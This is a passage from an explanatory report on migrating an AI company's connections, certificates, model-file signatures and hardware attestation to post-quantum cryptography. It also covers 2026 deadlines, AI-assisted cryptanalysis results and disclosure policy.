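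The US government follows much the same order. In *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Vought (2026) tells federal agencies to move key establishment on their most important systems between 2028 and 2030, and signatures in 2031. According to gHale (2026), in *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, the NSA's December advisory puts the inventory first, TLS 1.3 second, and software and firmware updates only fifth. In practice, some updates have to come earlier, because OpenSSL, one of the most widely used cryptographic libraries, has included ML-KEM only since version 3.5.0, released in April 2025.

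### One handshake before and after

Suppose a user opens the company's chatbot in a browser. With TLS 1.3 and the old algorithms, the two sides exchange these messages:

1. The browser sends a list of the algorithms it supports and an X25519 value.
2. The server replies with its own X25519 value. Both sides derive keys and encrypt everything that follows.
3. The server sends its certificate and signs a hash of all the messages so far with the certificate's private key.
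4. The browser checks the certificate and the signature. Each side also sends a short check value computed from the whole exchange, and then the browser sends the user's question.

Hybrid key establishment changes only the first two messages, adding an ML-KEM public key to the browser's and an ML-KEM ciphertext to the server's.

The server still proves its identity with an RSA or elliptic-curve signature. An attacker who had a large quantum computer during the conversation could forge that signature, pose as the server and read the question as it arrived. Replacing the certificate with a post-quantum one changes the third message and prevents this attack, provided the browser no longer accepts the old kind.

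Browsers usually send a plain X25519 value alongside the hybrid one. If the server doesn't support the hybrid, it uses the plain value, and the user notices nothing. If the browser's first message contains no value that the server can use, the server requests another, which adds a round trip. Cloudflare, whose network sits between many websites and their visitors, avoids this extra round trip when connecting to its customers' servers. It tests in advance which algorithms each server supports and tries the most secure one first, as its *Automatic Key Exchange* (2026) describes.

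An attacker on the network could try to force the old algorithm by deleting the hybrid from the browser's first message. This fails today because the server signs the messages it received, so the browser would detect any difference from what it sent. Feisty Duck's *The State of Post-Quantum Cryptography* points out that this protection depends on public-key cryptography. Once an attacker can forge old certificates, a browser that still accepts them is vulnerable even if the website has a post-quantum certificate.

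### Weights in transfers and backups

Engineers often copy model files with OpenSSH, the usual program for remote login, instead of over a web connection. OpenSSH has used a post-quantum hybrid by default since version 9.0, released in 2022, so a transfer between two up-to-date machines is probably protected already. Since version 10.1, it also warns the user when a connection uses an older method. The company should look for machines that run old versions and for scripts that name a particular algorithm.

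For backups, the company rewraps any file key that an RSA key protects. It should test the new wrapping by restoring a backup, and then delete the old wrapped keys, including those on tapes and in storage snapshots.

In his memo, Vought also tells agencies to avoid protocols based on symmetric keys, but gives no reason. This seems to conflict with the advice to send weights encrypted with an AES key that both sites already hold. A federal contractor can follow both by sending the AES-encrypted file through a hybrid connection.

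### Certificates

A typical web handshake carries five signatures and two public keys. With ML-DSA-44, the smallest version of ML-DSA, they take up $5 \times 2{,}420 + 2 \times 1{,}312 = 14{,}724$ bytes, compared with about 450 for elliptic curves. A server can usually send about 14,600 bytes before waiting for an acknowledgement, so the larger signatures and keys would often add another round trip.

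Merkle Tree Certificates, which the IETF is still developing, avoid most of this. GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026) explains the design. A certificate authority adds each website's key to a log and signs a checkpoint for the whole log. The certificate carries a short proof that its entry is in the log, and browsers fetch the signed checkpoints separately. For a log of a million entries, the proof is a chain of 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. With one public key and one signature, the total is 4,372 bytes, less than a third of the first figure. A browser without a recent checkpoint still needs a larger certificate.

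Cloudflare has completed a pilot with Chrome and aims to be ready to issue these certificates by the end of March 2027, but it still needs approval before Chrome will trust them. Google plans to set the entry requirements for other certificate authorities by the third quarter of 2027, according to Digital Watch's news roundup *Deepfake scams target Indian global executives*. Until then, the company can do little for its public website except automate certificate issuance and check that its servers can hold two kinds of certificate at once.

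The company can switch connections between its own servers to post-quantum certificates without waiting for browsers to support them. It can run a private certificate authority that signs with ML-DSA, install the authority's root certificate at both ends of each connection, and then remove the old roots. Valenta and Guthrie, in *Post-quantum authentication to origins is now supported*, describe how Cloudflare did this for connections to its customers' servers. They stress removing the old roots, because a server that trusts both kinds of certificate is only as secure as the older kind. They recommend ML-DSA-44 for most uses.

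Both ends of a connection also have to support the same algorithm. *Let's stay encrypted* (Westerbaan, 2026) lists 45 candidates for a post-quantum certificate, counting hybrids and variants of SLH-DSA, so a company can't tell from a supplier's claim that its product "supports post-quantum certificates" whether it will work with the company's other systems. Westerbaan, a researcher at Cloudflare, would prefer a hybrid of ML-DSA-44 and an elliptic curve but concludes that ML-DSA-44 alone is the safest choice for compatibility. Its smaller security margin matters less here, because the company can replace a weakened certificate.

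### Signing model files

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, maintains a specification and a tool for signing models. The tool signs a manifest, which lists the hashes of the model's files, and stores the result in a separate file. A developer can sign with a private key, with a certificate, or through Sigstore, a service that issues a short-lived certificate to a logged-in person and records the signature in a public log.

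Version 1.0 of the tool, from April 2025, signs with elliptic-curve keys and has no post-quantum option. The company should test that a newer release can create and verify a post-quantum signature before relying on it. If the company signs through Sigstore, changing its own key isn't enough, because Sigstore's certificates and log have their own signatures.

The company doesn't need to wait for the tool. OpenSSL 3.5 can produce SLH-DSA signatures, so the company can sign the same manifest a second time and ship both signatures with the model. The changeover has four stages:

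1. Send the new public key and the new checking program to every server, under the old signature, while that signature is still trustworthy.
2. Sign each new release with both algorithms.
3. Add the new signature to every older release still in use, after comparing its hashes with the originals.
4. Set the servers to refuse any model without a valid new signature.

The first three stages add no protection without the fourth, because an intruder who can forge the old signature would leave out the new one. To test the fourth stage, the company tries to load a harmless model that carries only the old signature, which the server should reject.

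### Attestation and firmware keys that cannot change

A chip has to sign an attestation report to get the weights' AES key from the key server. Nvidia's H100, for example, signs with a 384-bit elliptic-curve key that is unique to each chip. Moving to post-quantum attestation requires new checking software, which the company controls, but also a chip with a new kind of key and a new certificate chain, which have to come from the manufacturer.

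The company can upgrade the signature on the report later, because each report includes a fresh random number from the key server, which makes an old report useless to an attacker. But an attacker can record the message that delivers the AES key to the chip and decrypt it later, so the company should put that message inside a hybrid connection in step 2, years before it can replace the chips.

Standards for the hardware part now exist. SPDM, the protocol many chips use to identify themselves to the rest of a server, gained post-quantum algorithms in version 1.4 in 2025. The second generation of Caliptra, an open root-of-trust design that AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia developed together, includes circuits for ML-DSA and ML-KEM. A particular accelerator may still lack post-quantum algorithms, so the company should ask which algorithm the chip uses to sign its attestation reports and which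 it uses to check its firmware.

Firmware is harder to move because the program that checks its signatures is often as permanent as the key. Some chips have spare slots for additional keys, but these help only if the program in the chip can also check signatures made with the new algorithm. For equipment already in use, NSA (2026) tells operators to plan to replace the hardware where necessary.

Until the replacement arrives, the company can reduce the risk by keeping the servers' management ports off the general network, so that an attacker with a forged update cannot deliver it. It can also check each update against a post-quantum signature of its own before passing it on. Some motherboards have a separate security chip that inspects the firmware before the processor starts, and that chip may be easier to update or replace.

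### What cloud providers offer

A company that rents its computers from a cloud provider depends on what that provider supports. By the end of 2025, Amazon's key-management service accepted hybrid connections and could sign with ML-DSA. Google's equivalent offered ML-DSA, SLH-DSA and ML-KEM in preview, and Microsoft had added ML-KEM and ML-DSA to Windows. All three companies signed Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), in which eight companies support a faster migration but set no common deadline.

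These offers mostly cover the provider's own entry points. The customer still has to choose the right settings, update its own software and check the connections between its rented machines.

### Costs and adoption

Hybrid key establishment adds little time or data to a connection. Ristic cites a 2024 measurement by Google in which the median handshake took 4% longer. If a handshake takes 100 milliseconds, that is 4 milliseconds, too little to notice before a chatbot reply that takes several seconds. Each connection also transfers 2,272 more bytes, so a service with 100 million new connections a day would transfer about 227 gigabytes more per day, less than a quarter of the size of a one-terabyte model file. An agent that makes thousands of short calls can keep connections open and use one handshake for many calls.

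Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) reported that most human traffic to its network used post-quantum encryption by late October that year. The share has risen since, but adoption is much lower among the servers behind that network.

| What has post-quantum protection | Date | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key establishment, human connections to Cloudflare | August 2026 | 71% | Ristic |
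| The same | December 2026 | 73% | GeekRadar |
| Key establishment, the million most popular websites | March 2025 | 28% | Westerbaan |
| The same | February 2026 | 41% | Westerbaan |
| Key establishment, servers behind Cloudflare | August 2026 | 11% | Ristic |
| Certificates on the public web | March 2026 | None | Westerbaan |

The gap between 73% and 11% matters to any AI company that uses such a network. The user's browser connects to Cloudflare, which passes the question to the company's server over a second connection. The first connection could therefore be post-quantum while the second carries the same question across the internet under X25519 alone.

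The move to post-quantum certificates has barely started. gHale quotes Shachar Hirshberg, chief executive of the security company Artemis, who says that 95% of the certificates the company sees at its customers still use RSA-2048 and none are post-quantum.

### What goes wrong and how to test for it

Some network equipment drops the larger messages. The browser's first message used to fit in one packet of about 1,500 bytes, but with an ML-KEM key it usually needs two. Some firewalls and older servers read only the first packet, then close the connection or stop responding. Typically, only people with new browsers see timeouts, or the failures all come from one office. To test for this, the company connects from each of its networks with hybrid key exchange on and then off. If only the first attempt fails, some device along the way needs an update. To test certificates before post-quantum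 ones are available, Westerbaan suggests adding dummy certificates to the chain to imitate their size.

Silent fallback is harder to spot because everything appears to work. Westerbaan warns that many published examples of good server settings unintentionally switch off the hybrid. An administrator who copies one may undo the migration on that server without seeing an error.

OpenSSL can test a single server. Its output shows X25519MLKEM768 if the connection used the hybrid and x25519 alone if it fell back (Gupta, 2026). The testing computer needs OpenSSL 3.5.0 or later because earlier versions can't offer the hybrid, so a scanner using one would report that every server had fallen back. Helme (2026), in *Top 1 Million Analysis*, had to move a web-scanning program to that version before it could detect post-quantum connections.

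A successful test covers only one path, and a large service may have hundreds of servers behind the same address. The company should therefore log the algorithm each connection actually used and raise an alarm if the share of connections using the hybrid drops. Cloudflare's *Is your domain using post-quantum encryption?* (2026) announced such logs for its customers. On internal links, where the company controls both ends, it should also try to connect with the old algorithm alone, which should fail once the migration is complete.

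A forgotten internal service that depends on the old algorithms may work normally until the company switches them off. Suppose a program written in 2021 copies training checkpoints to a storage server on the first of each month. A week of monitoring could miss it, so the company should spend at least a full month recording which algorithms its internal traffic uses. It can then disable the old ones for an announced hour, see what breaks, and restore them. It should repeat this test at different times of day and once while the monthly jobs are running.

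Suppliers can also delay the work. The NSA's *Cybersecurity Advisories & Guidance* includes a sheet of post-quantum questions to ask vendors. The company should ask for a delivery date in writing and then test the supplier's connection itself, because "supported" may mean the feature exists but is off by default. If the supplier has no date, the company can route the traffic through an encrypted tunnel that uses the hybrid. The tunnel protects the data only between its two ends, so the far end should be as close to the supplier's server as possible.

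Software updates can themselves cause failures. Valenta and Guthrie admit that one of Cloudflare's central programs went four years without a full update of its cryptographic library. When engineers installed the new version to get post-quantum certificates, it also enforced a rule about certificate contents that the old version had ignored. Weeks of testing and a slow rollout didn't reveal the problem, and on 10 June 2026 the program began rejecting a small number of customers' certificates. Cloudflare rolled the change back and added an exception. Companies that update their libraries regularly can deal with such changes one at a time. They should also keep the previous version ready to restore.

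### The deadlines

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 22 June 2026, sets the main US dates. It covers federal agencies' high-value assets and their high-impact systems, whose failure could do severe harm. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, says the order moves the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030, but the memo from Vought still gives agencies until 2035 for their remaining systems.

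| Who set the date | What it covers | Date |
|---|---|---|
| NSA, CNSA 2.0 | New purchases for US national security systems | From 1 January 2027 |
| ANSSI | Products seeking French security certification | From 2027 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Their own systems | First half of 2027, critical systems earlier |
| Cloudflare | Its own products and infrastructure | End of 2027 |
| Google | Its own systems | 2029 |
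| Executive Order 14306 | TLS 1.3 at US federal agencies | 2 January 2030 |
| Executive Order 14409 | Key establishment on agencies' most important systems | 31 December 2030 |
| Executive Order 14409 | Signatures on the same systems | 31 December 2031 |
| EU roadmap of June 2025 | First steps in every member state; high-risk uses; medium-risk uses where feasible | End of 2026; end of 2030; end of 2035 |
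| British roadmap of March 2025 | Inventory and plan; highest-priority systems; everything | 2028; 2031; 2035 |

Infosecurity Magazine reported the French date. Cloudflare's date was 2029 until Cloudflare (2026) brought it forward in December. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish several years from now, but moved their dates because of the weaknesses their models found. The British roadmap is advice, and its dates may become earlier. Richard Horne, who heads Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, responded to the NSA's advisory by urging organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to speed up.

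Contractors face a further deadline, because Executive Order 14409 calls for a rule requiring "covered contractors" to comply with NIST's cryptographic standards by the end of 2030. The order doesn't define the term, as the law firm Wiley notes in *The Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation* (2026). The proposed rule is due by 19 December 2026, and an AI company that sells to the US government should check whether the rule covers it.

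### The retirement of SHA-1

Almost every web certificate once used the hash function SHA-1. In 2005 Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues found a way to produce two inputs with the same hash far faster than by trial and error, so somebody might eventually be able to forge a certificate. NIST ruled out SHA-1 for new federal signatures from 2014. Public certificate authorities stopped issuing SHA-1 certificates in January 2016, and Chrome began rejecting them a year later. In February 2017, Google and the Dutch research institute CWI published two different files with the same SHA-1 hash.

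The web finished moving away from SHA-1 about a month before the first public demonstration of the weakness and twelve years after the warning. Most of the movement came after September 2014, when Google announced that Chrome would start marking sites with SHA-1 certificates as insecure, and the move was complete 28 months later. Website owners evidently move faster when a browser enforces a deadline than when a weakness is published.

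Devices took longer. In early 2016 the payment company Worldpay still had about 10,000 card terminals that couldn't accept the newer certificates, and needed an exception to keep them working. NIST plans to end all remaining federal use of SHA-1 by the end of 2030, 25 years after Wang's result.

Replacing SHA-1 was also easier, because its successor was already in most software and kept certificates about the same size. Post-quantum signatures are much larger, and the public web had no certificates that used them in March 2026. If browsers begin accepting them widely in late 2027, agencies will have about four years until the end of 2031. That is longer than the final stage of the web's move away from SHA-1, so the date is realistic for websites and internal servers. The date is doubtful for equipment with fixed keys unless agencies start replacing that equipment now.

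The 2030 date for key establishment looks achievable. Support among the million most popular websites rose by 13 percentage points in 11 months. At that pace it would reach 95% around the end of 2029, although the last few per cent usually take longest.

Anthropic and OpenAI can realistically move their connections and internal certificates to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, because they control the software at both ends and the algorithms are already in standard libraries. They can't finish moving their public websites until browsers accept post-quantum certificates, or their accelerators without help from chip makers. They didn't specify in their statement whether the deadline includes either.

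## Responding when an encryption algorithm is found to be weaker

A migration takes years, and researchers may find a weakness in the old or new algorithms at any point. On 30 November 2026, for example, Anthropic published a quantum attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the new algorithms. Five days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had found weaknesses in cryptography now in use, but did not name the algorithms. Each time, the company with two data centres has to decide whether to change its plans.

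### What to ask about the news

Some claims that an encryption algorithm is weaker turn out to be wrong. In August 2026 Daniel Simon announced a fast quantum algorithm for lattice problems. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) reports that Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry soon proved that it cannot work. The fault was in the algorithm, so a better proof could not fix it. A similar claim by Yilei Chen in April 2024 lasted eight days. The company can usually wait a week or two before acting on a claim that no other researcher has checked.

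If the claim holds up, its importance depends on the answers to five questions:

- Which problem does the attack solve? It may solve a mathematical problem on which a whole family of algorithms depends, or exploit a mistake in one design. Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, used AI agents to break eight published designs, and every failure left the underlying problem intact. In one lattice-based voting system, a voter under coercion could no longer hide their vote.
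- At which parameters does it work? An attack on short or unusual keys may not extend to the sizes in use.
- What does it cost? In 2026 an Anthropic model cut the estimated cost of recovering a HAWK-512 signing key from $2^{150}$ logic operations to at most $2^{108}$. That is four trillion times cheaper, yet a billion computers doing a billion operations a second each would still need ten million years. (A looser way of counting puts the new cost near $2^{81}$, so two estimates are comparable only if they count the same thing.)
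- Does it need a quantum computer? If so, the immediate danger is to recorded traffic. An attack that runs on ordinary computers can also forge signatures as soon as it becomes affordable.
- Is it likely to improve? A new kind of attack usually has more room for improvement than one that specialists have refined for twenty years.

### Two candidates that fell in 2022

Rainbow was one of three finalists for NIST's post-quantum signature standard. Its public key is a system of quadratic equations that only the owner is meant to be able to solve, by separating it into secret layers. In February 2022, Ward Beullens recovered a secret key at the lowest security level in about 53 hours on a laptop. The break was severe because it defeated the scheme's central problem at proposed parameters with little computing power.

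Beullens had already weakened Rainbow with an earlier attack in 2020. Larger keys could have restored some security but would have removed much of Rainbow's advantage over its rivals, and NIST dropped Rainbow in July 2022. UOV, the older design that Rainbow built on, has no layers and survived.

SIKE was broken that same July, with much less warning. Its two parties established a shared key using secret maps between elliptic curves. Each also published where its map sent certain points, so that the other could finish computing the key. Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru recovered the secret by combining this extra information with a theorem from 1997. Their attack took about an hour on the smallest version and about 21 hours on the largest, which was in NIST's highest security category. No practical increase in key size would have made SIKE secure.

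The underlying design was eleven years old, and NIST had advanced SIKE to its fourth round only 25 days before the attack appeared. SQIsign also uses such maps but doesn't publish those points, so the attack doesn't apply to it. In both cases researchers exploited something the designers had added to make the scheme smaller or make it work. Structured lattices raise the same concern because their repeating pattern is there to save space.

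### The lattice results of 30 November

Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that Anthropic's unreleased Claude models produced four papers on lattices. The company shared drafts with outside cryptographers and the US government on 16 November and published the papers two weeks later. CIRG, the group of 21 cryptographers that reviewed the work, formed amid rumours that AI laboratories had broken the internet's encryption.

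The main paper concerns learning with errors, the noisy equations behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, in its structured form. Two numbers describe the structure. The degree $n$ is the size of each block of coefficients, which is 256 in ML-KEM. The rank $k$ is the number of blocks along each side, which is 2, 3 or 4 depending on the version. CIRG gives the attack's running time, apart from less important factors, as

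$$n^{\text{poly}(k)\,\log n},$$

where $\text{poly}(k)$ is some polynomial in the rank. If the rank stays fixed, this becomes $n^{O(\log n)}$, which mathematicians call quasi-polynomial. It grows faster than any fixed power of $n$ but far more slowly than an exponential such as $2^n$.

Such an attack can be a major discovery and still threaten nobody. Suppose, for example, that an older attack takes $2^{n/4}$ operations and a new one takes $n^{20\log_2 n}$, or equivalently $2^{20(\log_2 n)^2}$.

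| Degree | Older attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | $2^{64}$ | $2^{1280}$ |
| 1,024 | $2^{256}$ | $2^{2000}$ |
| 4,096 | $2^{1024}$ | $2^{2880}$ |
| 16,384 | $2^{4096}$ | $2^{3920}$ |
| 65,536 | $2^{16384}$ | $2^{5120}$ |

The new attack outperforms the old one only above a degree of about 15,500. At degree 256, the factor of 20 in its exponent makes it impractical. Ryan says the real attack also needs degrees far larger than the 256, 512 and 1,024 used in NIST's lattice schemes.

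The stronger versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA also don't help the attacker, because they keep the degree at 256 and raise the rank, which appears in the exponent of the attack's running time. If the exponent grew as $k^2$, where $k$ is the rank, going from rank 2 to rank 4 would quadruple it. The stronger version of FN-DSA instead doubles the degree, from 512 to 1,024. That is a reason to watch FN-DSA more closely, although its degrees are still far too small for the attack to be useful.

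In *Now It Can Be Told*, a blog post published before the paper's release, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) first wrote that structured lattice schemes were "not really 'post-quantum' at all". He is more cautious in an update quoted in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026). Having learned how steeply the required computation rises with the rank, he thinks the effect on encryption may depend strongly on whether anyone can improve that scaling.

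For the smallest versions, ML-KEM-512 and ML-DSA-44, CIRG says the attack would need far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations, even under assumptions that favour the attacker. $2^{1000}$ has 302 digits. If every atom in the observable universe were a quantum computer that had done a trillion operations a second since the Big Bang, their combined total would have only 110 digits. Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) describes the running time as longer than the life of the galaxy.

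By comparison, Google's design for breaking a 256-bit elliptic curve needs only about $2^{26}$ resource-intensive operations. Staying with elliptic curves because of the lattice news would mean choosing the algorithm that a quantum computer can break with far less effort.

The attack will probably improve. CIRG expects this in the near future, and Aaronson notes that researchers often reduce large constants. But NIST's benchmark for ML-KEM-512 is the work needed to search for an AES-128 key, about $2^{143}$ operations on an ordinary computer. Just to match that number, researchers would have to shrink the attack's exponent at least sevenfold, and each quantum operation would still require many more resources than an ordinary one.

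Anthropic tried to turn the method into a practical threat and concluded that it could not, but said its "long-term confidence" in the two standards had fallen. Both statements are reasonable. The discoverer's failed attempt is decent evidence that no practical attack will appear in the next year, but SIKE shows how little such evidence proves about the next decade. The company should add two events to its risk register: an attack whose required computation no longer rises steeply with the rank, and any version of the method that beats older attacks at degree 256.

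### Unstructured lattices and attacks on ordinary computers

The other three papers increased confidence in unstructured lattices, according to Otto. These lattices have no repeating blocks for the quantum attack to exploit. CIRG says the findings strengthen the theory behind such systems. In lattice cryptography, that theory consists largely of proofs that anyone who could break a system could also solve a lattice problem that researchers believe is hard.

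Anthropic also reported finding no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices and no better non-quantum attack on any mainstream lattice system. How reassuring this is depends on how thoroughly its models searched. CIRG therefore asks AI companies to share which attacks they tried, which systems withstood them and how much effort they spent on each system.

Aaronson asked years ago why NIST did not accept larger keys in exchange for less algebraic structure, and never got a fully convincing answer. The usual reason is size, and FrodoKEM's keys are too large to be worthwhile for billions of short web connections. But their size hardly matters on a link that carries a terabyte of model weights, so the company could add FrodoKEM to the hybrid key exchange between its data centres once it has a well-tested implementation.

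CIRG also mentions a separate group of attacks that need no quantum computer and come from a result about 3-SAT. This is the problem of deciding whether $n$ yes-or-no variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every combination takes $2^n$ steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that any method needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some fixed $c$ above zero. OpenAI proved this false in October 2026, and *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026) lists two further refutations, one by Claude and one by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* that the result does not show that P equals NP or provide a practical shortcut for every hard problem.

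To use it against a lattice scheme, an attacker rewrites the noisy equations as yes-or-no conditions on the bits of the secret and gives them to the new solver. Smart (2026), in *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, a document that ChatGPT wrote under the cryptographer Nigel Smart's direction, derives a running time of

$$2^{O(N/\sqrt{\log N})},$$

where $N$ is the number of links in the network of conditions. Without the square root, this would be an ordinary exponential attack. The square root helps very little. If $N$ grows a millionfold, from $2^{20}$ to $2^{40}$, the number dividing the exponent rises only from about 4.5 to 6.3. The solver pays off only for problems of astronomical size, so the method gives no practical attack.

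Gao, Han and Hu (2026), in *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families*, reach a similar result with a different method, developed with help from OpenAI's models. It builds one large list of short random vectors and uses it to test guesses for each number in the secret separately. For schemes such as ML-KEM, the time and memory are both about $2^{n/(2\ln\ln n)}$, where $n$ here counts all the numbers in the secret. The double logarithm $\ln\ln n$ grows slowly, from 1.9 for the 768 numbers of ML-KEM-768 to 2.6 for a million.

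Gao and colleagues do not show any loss of security at the parameter sizes in use. But their method also applies to FrodoKEM, so removing the lattice's algebraic structure does not protect a scheme from every theoretical advance. A fallback has to be an algorithm that is not based on lattices, such as HQC or SLH-DSA.

### The disclosures of 2 to 5 December

News about older cryptography came two days after the lattice papers. On 2 December the NSA told the operators of US national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. One reason it gave was that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The same day, eight technology companies called for faster migration. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, who had received a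 briefing and advised organisations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves could be at risk.

The Record reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. Like the Americans, the Centre saw no immediate threat.

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI said that each had found weaknesses in encryption algorithms while testing unreleased models and had reported them to the US government. They described the weaknesses as mathematical, unrelated to the lattice papers and absent from NIST's post-quantum standards. They withheld the names of the algorithms, the methods and the exact dates of discovery. Both companies restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and brought their own migrations forward to 2027.

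Most of the five questions therefore have no official answer. The New York Times named elliptic curves as an area of concern on 7 December, and the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048. No official source has given a key size or a cost. The NSA describes the new threat as additional to the one from quantum computers, so an attacker can presumably exploit the weaknesses with ordinary computers.

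If the attack on elliptic curves works on an ordinary computer, the company should change the order of its work. It had put signatures after key establishment because it assumed that forging them would take a quantum computer. With this attack, attackers could begin forging signatures in the same week that they began reading recorded traffic. The company should start replacing its internal certificates and the signatures on its model files now, alongside the remaining connections.

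If elliptic curves are found to be weaker, a hybrid of X25519 and ML-KEM gives less protection against a flaw in ML-KEM, but it remains at least as strong as ML-KEM alone. The main concern is connections that use X25519 by itself.

### The NSA's action list and a critique

The NSA's advisory contains six steps, which R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) summarises:

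1. Make an inventory of the cryptography in use.
2. Configure TLS to refuse weaker options.
3. Set up new certificate authorities.
4. Reissue certificates and sign software again.
5. Update firmware.
6. Sort out what nobody can fix yet, and monitor it closely.

The accompanying press release adds that buyers should put the NSA's algorithm list into their contracts, prioritise firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust, and check that new systems have room for later algorithms.

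R Street, a US think tank that has long supported the migration, objects that the headline doesn't match the list. A configuration change may take a day, but most steps take months or years, and some must wait for others. For example, an agency can't issue new certificates before it has a new certificate authority. R Street wants operators to read "immediate" as an order to begin, because trying to finish immediately would almost certainly cause outages. It also points to a shortage of approved products. Only 16 post-quantum implementations had the required federal certification in September, so agencies have few suppliers.

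The distinction between beginning and finishing is sound, and the company's own order of work depends on it. But R Street goes too far in adding that the steps are the same however urgent the disclosure is. Even if the steps stay the same, urgency changes their order and how much disruption is worth accepting. Dropping X25519-only connections, for example, might cut off 5% of business customers. That isn't worth doing to guard against a quantum computer expected in 2035, but it could be worth doing against an attack that may work next year.

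### Advice that seems to conflict

The recommendations from that week range from doing nothing to migrating immediately. Much of the conflict comes from mixing advice for systems that already use post-quantum algorithms with advice for systems that don't.

| Adviser | Systems already using ML-KEM or ML-DSA | Systems still using RSA or elliptic curves |
|---|---|---|
| CIRG, 30 November | Use the highest level each application supports, and hybrids of different mathematics | Continue migrating |
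| Ryan, 1 December | Change nothing now | Watch for guidance from experts and standards bodies |
| NSA, 2 December | Keep room for later algorithms | Speed up immediately |
| R Street Institute, 2 December | No separate advice | Begin now, and finish in good order |

Ryan warns that a company is more likely to expose data by making a mistake while rushing to change keys or algorithms than by continuing to use ML-KEM. This is convincing for a working system. For example, an administrator might respond to an attack that nobody can run by hurriedly replacing the hybrid of X25519 and ML-KEM-768 with a stronger hybrid that half the clients don't support. Those clients may then fall back to X25519 alone, which would leave their users less safe than before.

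New systems can therefore start with ML-KEM-1024, the highest level, and existing ones can move to it during their next planned maintenance, after tests show that the other side supports it. Ryan's advice to watch for guidance before deploying is more out of date, because it concerned only the lattice results and the NSA issued its guidance the following day. If a system still uses RSA or elliptic curves, waiting for a final verdict on lattices now means keeping algorithms in which two companies may have found real weaknesses.

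### Whether to withhold the details

Anthropic handled its two discoveries differently. It gave reviewers the lattice papers for two weeks and then published everything, because no deployed system was in danger. Aaronson thought even two weeks was too long once rumours had started, since no imminent threat justified the secrecy. The December weaknesses affect systems in use, and Anthropic and OpenAI published almost nothing about them.

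The argument for withholding an attack method is that publishing it would help attackers immediately, long before most defenders could replace the algorithm. A patch for an ordinary bug can reach most computers in weeks, but replacing an algorithm takes years, and anyone who learned the method could use it throughout that time.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. The company can't rank its systems properly without knowing which algorithms and key sizes are weaker. Outside researchers can't check the claim, look for variants or confirm that the replacements are free of the flaw. The secret may not last, either. Two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, so a third group could do the same and might not tell anyone.

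The Turing Award-winning cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports delaying publication of a discovery while defenders assess it and install protections (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She opposes slowing the research, because mathematics spreads across national borders and beyond a few laboratories, and because cryptography has become trustworthy through open attempts to break it. Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products. *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) takes a similar position.

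Anthropic and OpenAI cite her argument in their statement, but *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that both companies have since paused their cryptography work at the government's request. On 8 December Anthropic barred all customers from using Claude to find new attacks on widely used cryptography, including the post-quantum standards. It expects this to affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions with its Opus models, but acknowledges that the filter may also block work on designing new cryptography and on related mathematics.

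Grubbs (2026), in *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, objects that engineers will lose these tools just when they need them to judge the new attacks and design replacements. The share of sessions affected is little comfort, since few people do cryptographic research and the restriction affects nearly all of them. The NSA denies that it wants to slow technological progress. In practice, the company may hear of the next weakness later and from fewer independent sources.

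Researchers who find a weakness have options between full publication and silence. When Google improved the quantum attack on elliptic curves, it kept the algorithm secret and published a zero-knowledge proof, as Cloudflare explains. The proof convinces readers that Google has an algorithm with the stated properties without showing how it works. The same approach could show which algorithms the December weaknesses affect and roughly what resources an attack would require.

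Partial disclosure has to be done carefully. Before the lattice paper came out, the cryptocurrency executive Charles Hoskinson posted a hash of its title so he could later prove he had known it. Michael DeBono recovered the title by having AI models guess plausible titles until one matched. A hash hides a text only if nobody can guess the text. Adding a long random number to the title before hashing it would have prevented this recovery.

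The better policy is to keep the methods secret for a limited time and name the affected algorithms and key sizes soon. Naming them would help attackers know where to look, but Prince's warning and the press reports have already given much of that away. It would also help defenders decide what to fix. If the weaknesses turn out to affect only some elliptic curves, a company that knew which ones could replace those first.

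### Building systems that can change algorithms

How quickly the company can respond to the next warning will depend on decisions it made earlier. In practice, crypto-agility consists of five pieces of engineering.

**Algorithm identifiers.** Every encrypted file, wrapped key and signature should have a short label naming the algorithms that produced it. Some programs recognise an ML-KEM-768 ciphertext only by its length of 1,088 bytes, and fail when they receive anything else. Each label should identify a complete set of algorithms, such as ML-KEM-1024 with P-384 and AES-256, so that nobody can assemble an untested combination.

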